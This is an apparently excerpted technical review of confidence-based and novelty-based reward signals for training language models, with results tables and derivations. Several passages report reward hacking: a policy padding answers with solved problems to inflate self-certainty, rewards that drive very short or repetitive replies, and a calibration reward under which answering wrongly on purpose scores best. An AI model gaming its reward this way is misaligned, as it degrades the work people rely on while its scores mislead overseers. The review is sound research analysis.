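Let $n$ be the number of tokens in a reply, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy's probabilities for token $t$, given the text so far. The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are spread out. The uniform distribution $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ |
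| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Majority vote | 1 if the reply's final answer is the most common among the sampled replies, otherwise 0 |

With only two possible tokens, raising the probability of the more likely one from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the token-level entropy reward from −0.33 to −0.06 and self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61. The entropy reward cannot rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit. Self-certainty also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how small the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are.

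### Why confidence can be a useful reward

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote among many samples picks the right answer, and training on that vote can raise accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer, and training on it lowers accuracy from 30% to nearly zero.

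*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority-vote training converges on the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every update makes progress. When they checked this on four mathematics problems, the majority answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 updates.

They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

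### Early successes

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and compared Intuitor with rewards for correct answers and for majority answers. The table gives percentages, and AlpacaEval is a win rate on general instructions:

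| Reward | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 7.1 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming. But the run lasted only 58 updates, too few to show any later decline.

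The policy also learned to exploit the reward when a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty. By about the 100th update, it had learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Calculating self-certainty with the current policy prevented the exploit in the experiment.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained six instruction-tuned models using token-level entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME. Rewarding only correct formatting raised the scores to 77.4% and 15.6%, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

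However, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the models on the same problems they used for testing, although without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, which has separate training problems. On that test, Mistral-7B gained 11.1 percentage points, but the other five models gained at most 1.1. The larger gains on the other tests may therefore depend on practising the test problems. The researchers also warn that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically.

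### Gains that did not last

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on 7,500 problems and followed their accuracy for 80 updates. These are the MATH500 results with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
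| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

Two general models improved and then fell below their starting accuracy, while the instruction-tuned model declined from the start. The mathematics model kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its stronger knowledge of the subject. Whether accuracy declined also depended on the reward and the test. With a reward based on token-level entropy, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the 2025 AIME.

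Much of the early gain came from formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B found the right answer to 291 MATH500 problems but put only 260 of those answers in the required format. After 20 updates, it found 289 and formatted 288 correctly. After 40 updates, it found only 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for this last figure, but its breakdown of the replies adds up to 261.)

The models also became less likely to use words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a check or another approach. Zhang and colleagues argue that this change at first stopped the models from rambling past the length limit, but later made them commit to their first idea too soon.

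They suggest that models with high initial entropy benefit more. To test this, they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of at least 0.49 improved, while a blend at 0.44 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.38 improved little or not at all. But instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a gain. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on competition problems.

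### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues compared all five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each reward, they separately tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of replies sampled per problem. The rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty and majority vote | Gradual decline |
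| Probability | Very short answers |
| Token-level and trajectory-level entropy | Repetition |

Self-certainty and majority vote lasted longest, with no collapse during one pass through the data. In a longer majority-vote run with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes. Agreement among the sampled replies rose while their accuracy fell.

The replies become very short because the reward is the product of the token probabilities. No token has a probability above 1, so adding a token can never raise the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reply scores 0.35 and a 100-token reply scores about 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out reasoning, even when it needs that reasoning to find the answer. When Zhao and colleagues used the logarithm of the product, reply length and accuracy also dropped sharply.

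Averaging over tokens removes this preference for brevity but rewards repetition. Suppose a 20-token answer has an average entropy of 1 nat per token. The model then adds 180 tokens that repeat a phrase, and because the repeats are easy to predict, their entropy is only 0.05 nats each. The new average is

$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 180 \times 0.05}{200} = 0.145 \text{ nats.}$$

The reward rises from −1 to −0.145 although the answer is no better. Average log-probability has the same weakness, because predictable tokens also have high probability. To remedy very short answers, He and colleagues suggest length normalisation. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the replies became too long and training became unstable. With an entropy reward, the same model ended up repeating a single character, whatever the prompt.

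Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so its formula does not rule out padding, and under the frozen scorer the model did pad its output with solved problems. He and colleagues think self-certainty declined more slowly because it sharpens the model's probabilities less. Majority vote depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward brevity or repetition.

### Whether a KL penalty or other tuning helps

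A KL penalty with a beta of 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority vote by only about 40 updates and made training more variable. It also helped little with the entropy and probability rewards. Self-certainty did not collapse with the penalty, but it was already fairly stable without one. The declines that Zhang and colleagues reported also happened with a beta of 0.005.

The mathematics suggests why such a small penalty has little effect. The KL divergence equals $-H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over whole replies, so the penalty rewards entropy while the confidence reward punishes it. For trajectory-level entropy, with replies of fixed length $n$ and the penalty averaged over tokens, the objective is

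$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[(\beta - 1)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]\Big].$$

At a beta of 0.005, the reward favors low entropy 200 times as strongly as the penalty favors high entropy. Whenever beta is below 1, the best policy always gives the reply that is most probable under the reference model, which is an extreme form of mode collapse. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would move this threshold, but all the betas reported for these experiments were 0.01 or lower.

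For majority vote, a beta of 0.005 lets training multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{200}$, so the penalty hardly limits it.

The KL penalty had a clearer benefit on code than on math, the subject the model was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, beta, from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 8.1% with no penalty and 15.3% at a beta of 0.005.

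Other settings changed the timing of collapse more. Under majority vote, runs that sampled 32 replies per problem collapsed within 180 updates and runs that sampled 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the training data. Updating on one problem at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, because the policy had already changed by the time it learned from most of the replies.

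### Predicting the collapse

He and colleagues found that the timing of collapse depended mainly on the starting model, especially on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. They doubt that initial entropy is enough to predict the timing. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the base model started with higher entropy than a fine-tuned version but collapsed sooner.

They propose using the time to collapse to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority vote generally gained more from ordinary training. With settings that sped up the collapse, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training.

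The paper describes this test as needing no correct answers, but it defines collapse as the point where "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. That measure compares each majority-vote reward with the reward based on the correct answer. Developers without correct answers would need another sign of collapse.

### Uses that remain defensible

Confidence rewards seem safer on a small set of problems. In the same study, majority-vote training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The policy diverged from the reference by 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice as much with 512.

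This makes it possible to adapt a model to a small batch of problems just before it solves them. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate test, without collapse. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and scores on other tests still rose. The model therefore gained something other than correct answers to those problems, perhaps better formatting or more consistent reasoning.

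Confidence can also serve as a warm-up for training with correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with self-certainty and then one pass with correct answers. The model scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. Combining the two signals in equal parts throughout training did not help.

### From reasoning to dialogue

None of these experiments trained a model on conversations. The nearest evidence is AlpacaEval, which tests single replies to general instructions. Training Qwen2.5-14B with Intuitor raised its score from 8.5% to 20.6%, compared with 17.5% for training on correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already chat, gained much less, from 11.1% to 12.4%. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from base models learning to follow instructions.

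Confidence is a good reward in dialogue only if a model's most predictable replies are also its most helpful. This is doubtful, because stock reassurance is easy to predict whether or not it helps. If a model usually gives generic advice and only occasionally asks a necessary question, rewarding confidence would make the question even rarer. A long conversation also gives the model more of its own text to repeat. Majority vote would need a way to decide when two differently worded replies count as the same answer, and it would discourage variety where several different replies are equally good.

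The teacher in the previous section was rewarded for being certain about its student. A chatbot can also state how confident it is in its own answer, and training can reward it for stating this accurately if the correct answers are known. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward of this kind can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

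Suppose the reward is $-(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 0.6, which gives an average reward of −0.24. It can get a higher reward of 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average reward for answering honestly to 0.36, which removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

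## Do rewards for novelty work alongside a KL penalty?

Rewards for novelty can work alongside a KL penalty, but most of the measured gains are small. The largest were on math problems that the original model seldom answered correctly. One common bonus has no effect under a KL penalty unless the trainer fixes the zero point of the reward.

### Why sampling may miss a good reply

A policy may almost never sample a good reply if it gives that reply a tiny probability. In most training, new replies come only from the randomness of sampling. Researchers call this passive exploration.

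Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how long this can take. They studied online DPO, which samples two replies from the current policy, asks a judge which is better, and retrains on all the comparisons so far. They considered a case with only two possible replies and a beta below about 0.087. For each such beta, some reference policy makes online DPO likely enough to fail that more luck is no remedy: with at least a fixed probability, it stays at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for

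$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right) \text{ rounds.}$$

That is about 260 rounds at a beta of 0.02, 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005.

Lowering beta brings much rarer replies into the best policy, though it doesn't make any given reply harder to find. The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show how often real reference models come close to it.

Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of replies sampled from the reference, which leaves more probability for other replies. The amount of data its guarantee requires no longer grows exponentially as beta shrinks. But the error bound still contains $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards, so the data required grows as $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 when $R$ is 1 and 485 million when $R$ is 5.

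*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth to comparisons between very unequal replies. Under the standard logistic model of preferences, a reply 10 points better than its rival loses about one comparison in 22,000, and a reply 11 points better loses about one in 60,000. Telling those two replies apart by pairing each with the same weak rival would take tens of thousands of comparisons. If the judge compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

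SE-POPO therefore trains in stages and compares each stage's policy with the one from the stage before. The amount of data its guarantee requires grows with the seventh power of the reward range, which is still steep but not exponential.

The practical gains were small. After three rounds of training Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 36.1% with DPO, 38.2% with XPO and 40.1% with SE-POPO. The three methods scored within one percentage point of each other on new prompts scored by the judge used in training. Xie and colleagues also found a gain of about 2 points for XPO on AlpacaEval, but warned that runs with different random seeds could differ by 3 to 4 points. Both exploration methods produced replies about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exploration term, which favours longer replies.

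### Curiosity and the noise problem

Curiosity methods reward novelty directly. In the most common version, a second network predicts what will follow each action, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the prediction error. As the agent revisits a situation, the network gets better at predicting what follows, and the bonus shrinks.

The classic failure of novelty rewards is that they draw the agent to noise. An agent exploring a maze, for example, might find a television showing random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so it can collect the bonus forever by watching.

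Text generation has less of this randomness, because the state after each token is the previous text plus that token. A predictor given the token can be wrong only because of its own limits. Strings it predicts poorly, such as gibberish, could still act like static. In conversation, the user's next message is also unpredictable, so a bonus for prediction errors could teach a chatbot to provoke erratic answers. The bonuses described earlier for learning about the user mostly reward better predictions instead.

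### How Curiosity-Driven RLHF works

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a prediction-error bonus to PPO and kept the KL penalty. The trainer computes the bonus for each token as follows:

1. The reference model reads the text so far, and a small network $\phi$ turns its last layer's activations into a vector, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. Another small network takes this vector and the policy's embedding of the chosen token, and predicts the vector for the text with that token added.
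3. The trainer compares the prediction, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$, with the actual vector. The bonus is zero if the token was among the policy's $k$ most probable choices, and otherwise it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert.$$

4. The trainer normalises the bonuses, multiplies them by a small weight, and adds them to the reward.

Sun and colleagues set $k$ to 1, so a token could earn a bonus only if it was not the policy's first choice. About 20% of tokens qualified. In a summarisation task, extending the bonus to every token left diversity about the same but reduced the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88.

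Curiosity relies on bonuses shrinking as tokens become familiar, and the normalisation may partly undo this. If every prediction error halves, dividing by the spread of the current errors restores the bonuses to at least their old size. A familiar token then loses its bonus only if it becomes more predictable than other tokens.

The researchers trained four models on general instructions and sampled ten replies per prompt. Lower similarity means that the replies differed more in meaning:

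| Model | Similarity before PPO | Similarity after ordinary PPO | Similarity with curiosity | Reward, ordinary PPO | Reward with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.731 | −1.01 | −0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.686 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.652 | 0.781 | 0.760 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.689 | 0.768 | 0.735 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

The curiosity reward recovered 17% to 48% of the variety in meaning that ordinary training had removed, with little change in reward. In summarisation it recovered only 6% to 18%. Variety in wording improved more, and for some models exceeded the level before PPO.

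The curiosity bonus and the KL penalty did not work against each other in these tests. When Sun and colleagues raised beta, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.05 to 0.075, diversity rose and the reward fell. The bonus increased diversity further at both values. The reward scores came from the reward model used in training, so reward hacking might not show up in them. But GPT-4 gave all four curiosity-trained models higher overall scores on a separate benchmark, which makes serious hacking less likely.

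### A bonus that encourages nothing

Optimism is another way to encourage exploration. Among reward models that fit the judges' comparisons about equally well, the trainer favors the one under which a policy could earn the most reward. The policy then tries replies that might be excellent, and if they aren't, new comparisons correct the reward model.

A common way to do this is to train the reward model $r$ with a bonus for the best achievable KL-regularised value. For one prompt, this is

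$$V(r) = \max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model adds 5 points to every reply to a prompt, the bonus rises by 5. The fit to the judges' preferences stays the same, because comparisons depend only on differences between rewards. The best policy also stays the same, as it does when potential-based shaping adds a constant. The reward model can therefore raise the bonus by any amount without making an untried reply more attractive.

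Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that reward models trained with and without this bonus lead to the same policies. Their proof writes the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does, which fixes the reward's additive constant so that $V(r)$ is always zero. If the constant isn't fixed, training can increase the bonus without limit, but the bonus still doesn't favour any reply over another.

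### Fixing the zero point

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, had already noticed the problem with the constant. Their method, VPO, requires the average reward over a fixed distribution of calibration replies to be zero. If the reference policy supplies those replies, the bonus becomes

$$V(r) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The bonus now rewards distance from the reference, measured in the opposite direction to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model suggests a walk 90% of the time and a museum 10%, and no judge has compared the two. At a beta of 0.1, a reward model that scores the museum 0.5 higher gets a bonus of 0.23, while one that scores the walk 0.5 higher gets 0.04. Training therefore favours the museum until comparisons show it is worse.

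This repair makes the bonus optimistic, but VPO's bound on total shortfall still depends exponentially on $1/\beta$. The bound contains $\exp(C/\beta)$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward model's parameters. Li and colleagues add that in practice VPO calibrates with rejected replies, whose average reward may not be zero.

According to Li and colleagues, another method, SELM, cancels the constant by subtracting the reward of a reply drawn from the reference model. XPO uses a similar term but derives it differently. Li and colleagues accept that all three methods, as implemented, meet their own condition for optimism. Their proof therefore undermines a common justification for such bonuses more than it undermines the algorithms.

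### Other divergences

Li and colleagues also studied other divergences in place of the ordinary KL penalty. If they fix the constant to correspond to DPO, the bonus no longer vanishes, but it favours replies that are already likely under the reference. With forward KL, the bonus equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is highest when the policy copies the reference. The Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, has the same effect.

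They extend this conclusion to the chi-squared divergence, but their formula contradicts it. The bonus becomes beta times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference, which is lowest when the two are equal. They prove only that the bonus is stationary at that point and don't check whether it is a maximum or a minimum.

In training, the unrepaired bonus lowered the win rate in three of four tests with forward KL and Hellinger penalties. With the ordinary KL penalty, the results were identical to DPO's, as the theorem implies.

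### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus, is a family of terms that favour replies the reference rarely gives. The simplest version for an ordinary KL penalty is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi(y \mid x)].$$

This pushes each reply's probability down in proportion to its probability under the reference. It pushes the walk down nine times as strongly as the museum, so probability moves towards the museum. Other versions use $1/\pi$ or a similar decreasing function. In practice, the trainer applies the bonus only to rejected replies, to avoid making preferred replies less probable.

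The researchers trained two models on general instructions for three rounds and repeated each experiment five times. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the three versions of the bonus raised the average win rate over DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points for Mistral-Instruct and by 1.0 to 1.7 points for Llama-3-8B. Across all three divergences, 13 of 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also chose the best of several bonus weights, which could have inflated the gains. The variety of wording hardly changed.

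The bonus helped more in mathematics when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained it on the remaining 12,000, with a program checking the answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

| Benchmark | DPO | General Exploratory Bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
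| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

This supports the theory that deliberate exploration matters most when passive sampling seldom succeeds. But a program checked these answers. If a learned reward model scored them instead, rewarding novelty could lead a chatbot to new ways of exploiting that model's errors. Online training collects fresh comparisons, which give judges a chance to correct such errors, but Curiosity-Driven RLHF keeps its reward model fixed.

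### Tests in conversation

None of these experiments trained a model on multi-turn dialogue. The closest test was MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and one follow-up. With curiosity, second-turn scores out of 10 rose from 5.15 to 5.46 for Gemma-7B and from 3.10 to 3.57 for Llama-3.2-1B, but stayed at 4.45 for Gemma-2B and fell from 5.47 to 5.45 for Llama-3.2-3B. In Cen and colleagues' tests, the model trained with VPO scored 7.21 on the second turn after three rounds of training, compared with 7.06 for the one trained with DPO. Both models were trained on single-turn conversations.

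The theory behind XPO doesn't extend directly to dialogue either. Its guarantee requires that each action determines the next state, which is true when a model adds a token to its own reply but not when the next state depends on a person's answer. Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective would need further changes to handle such randomness.
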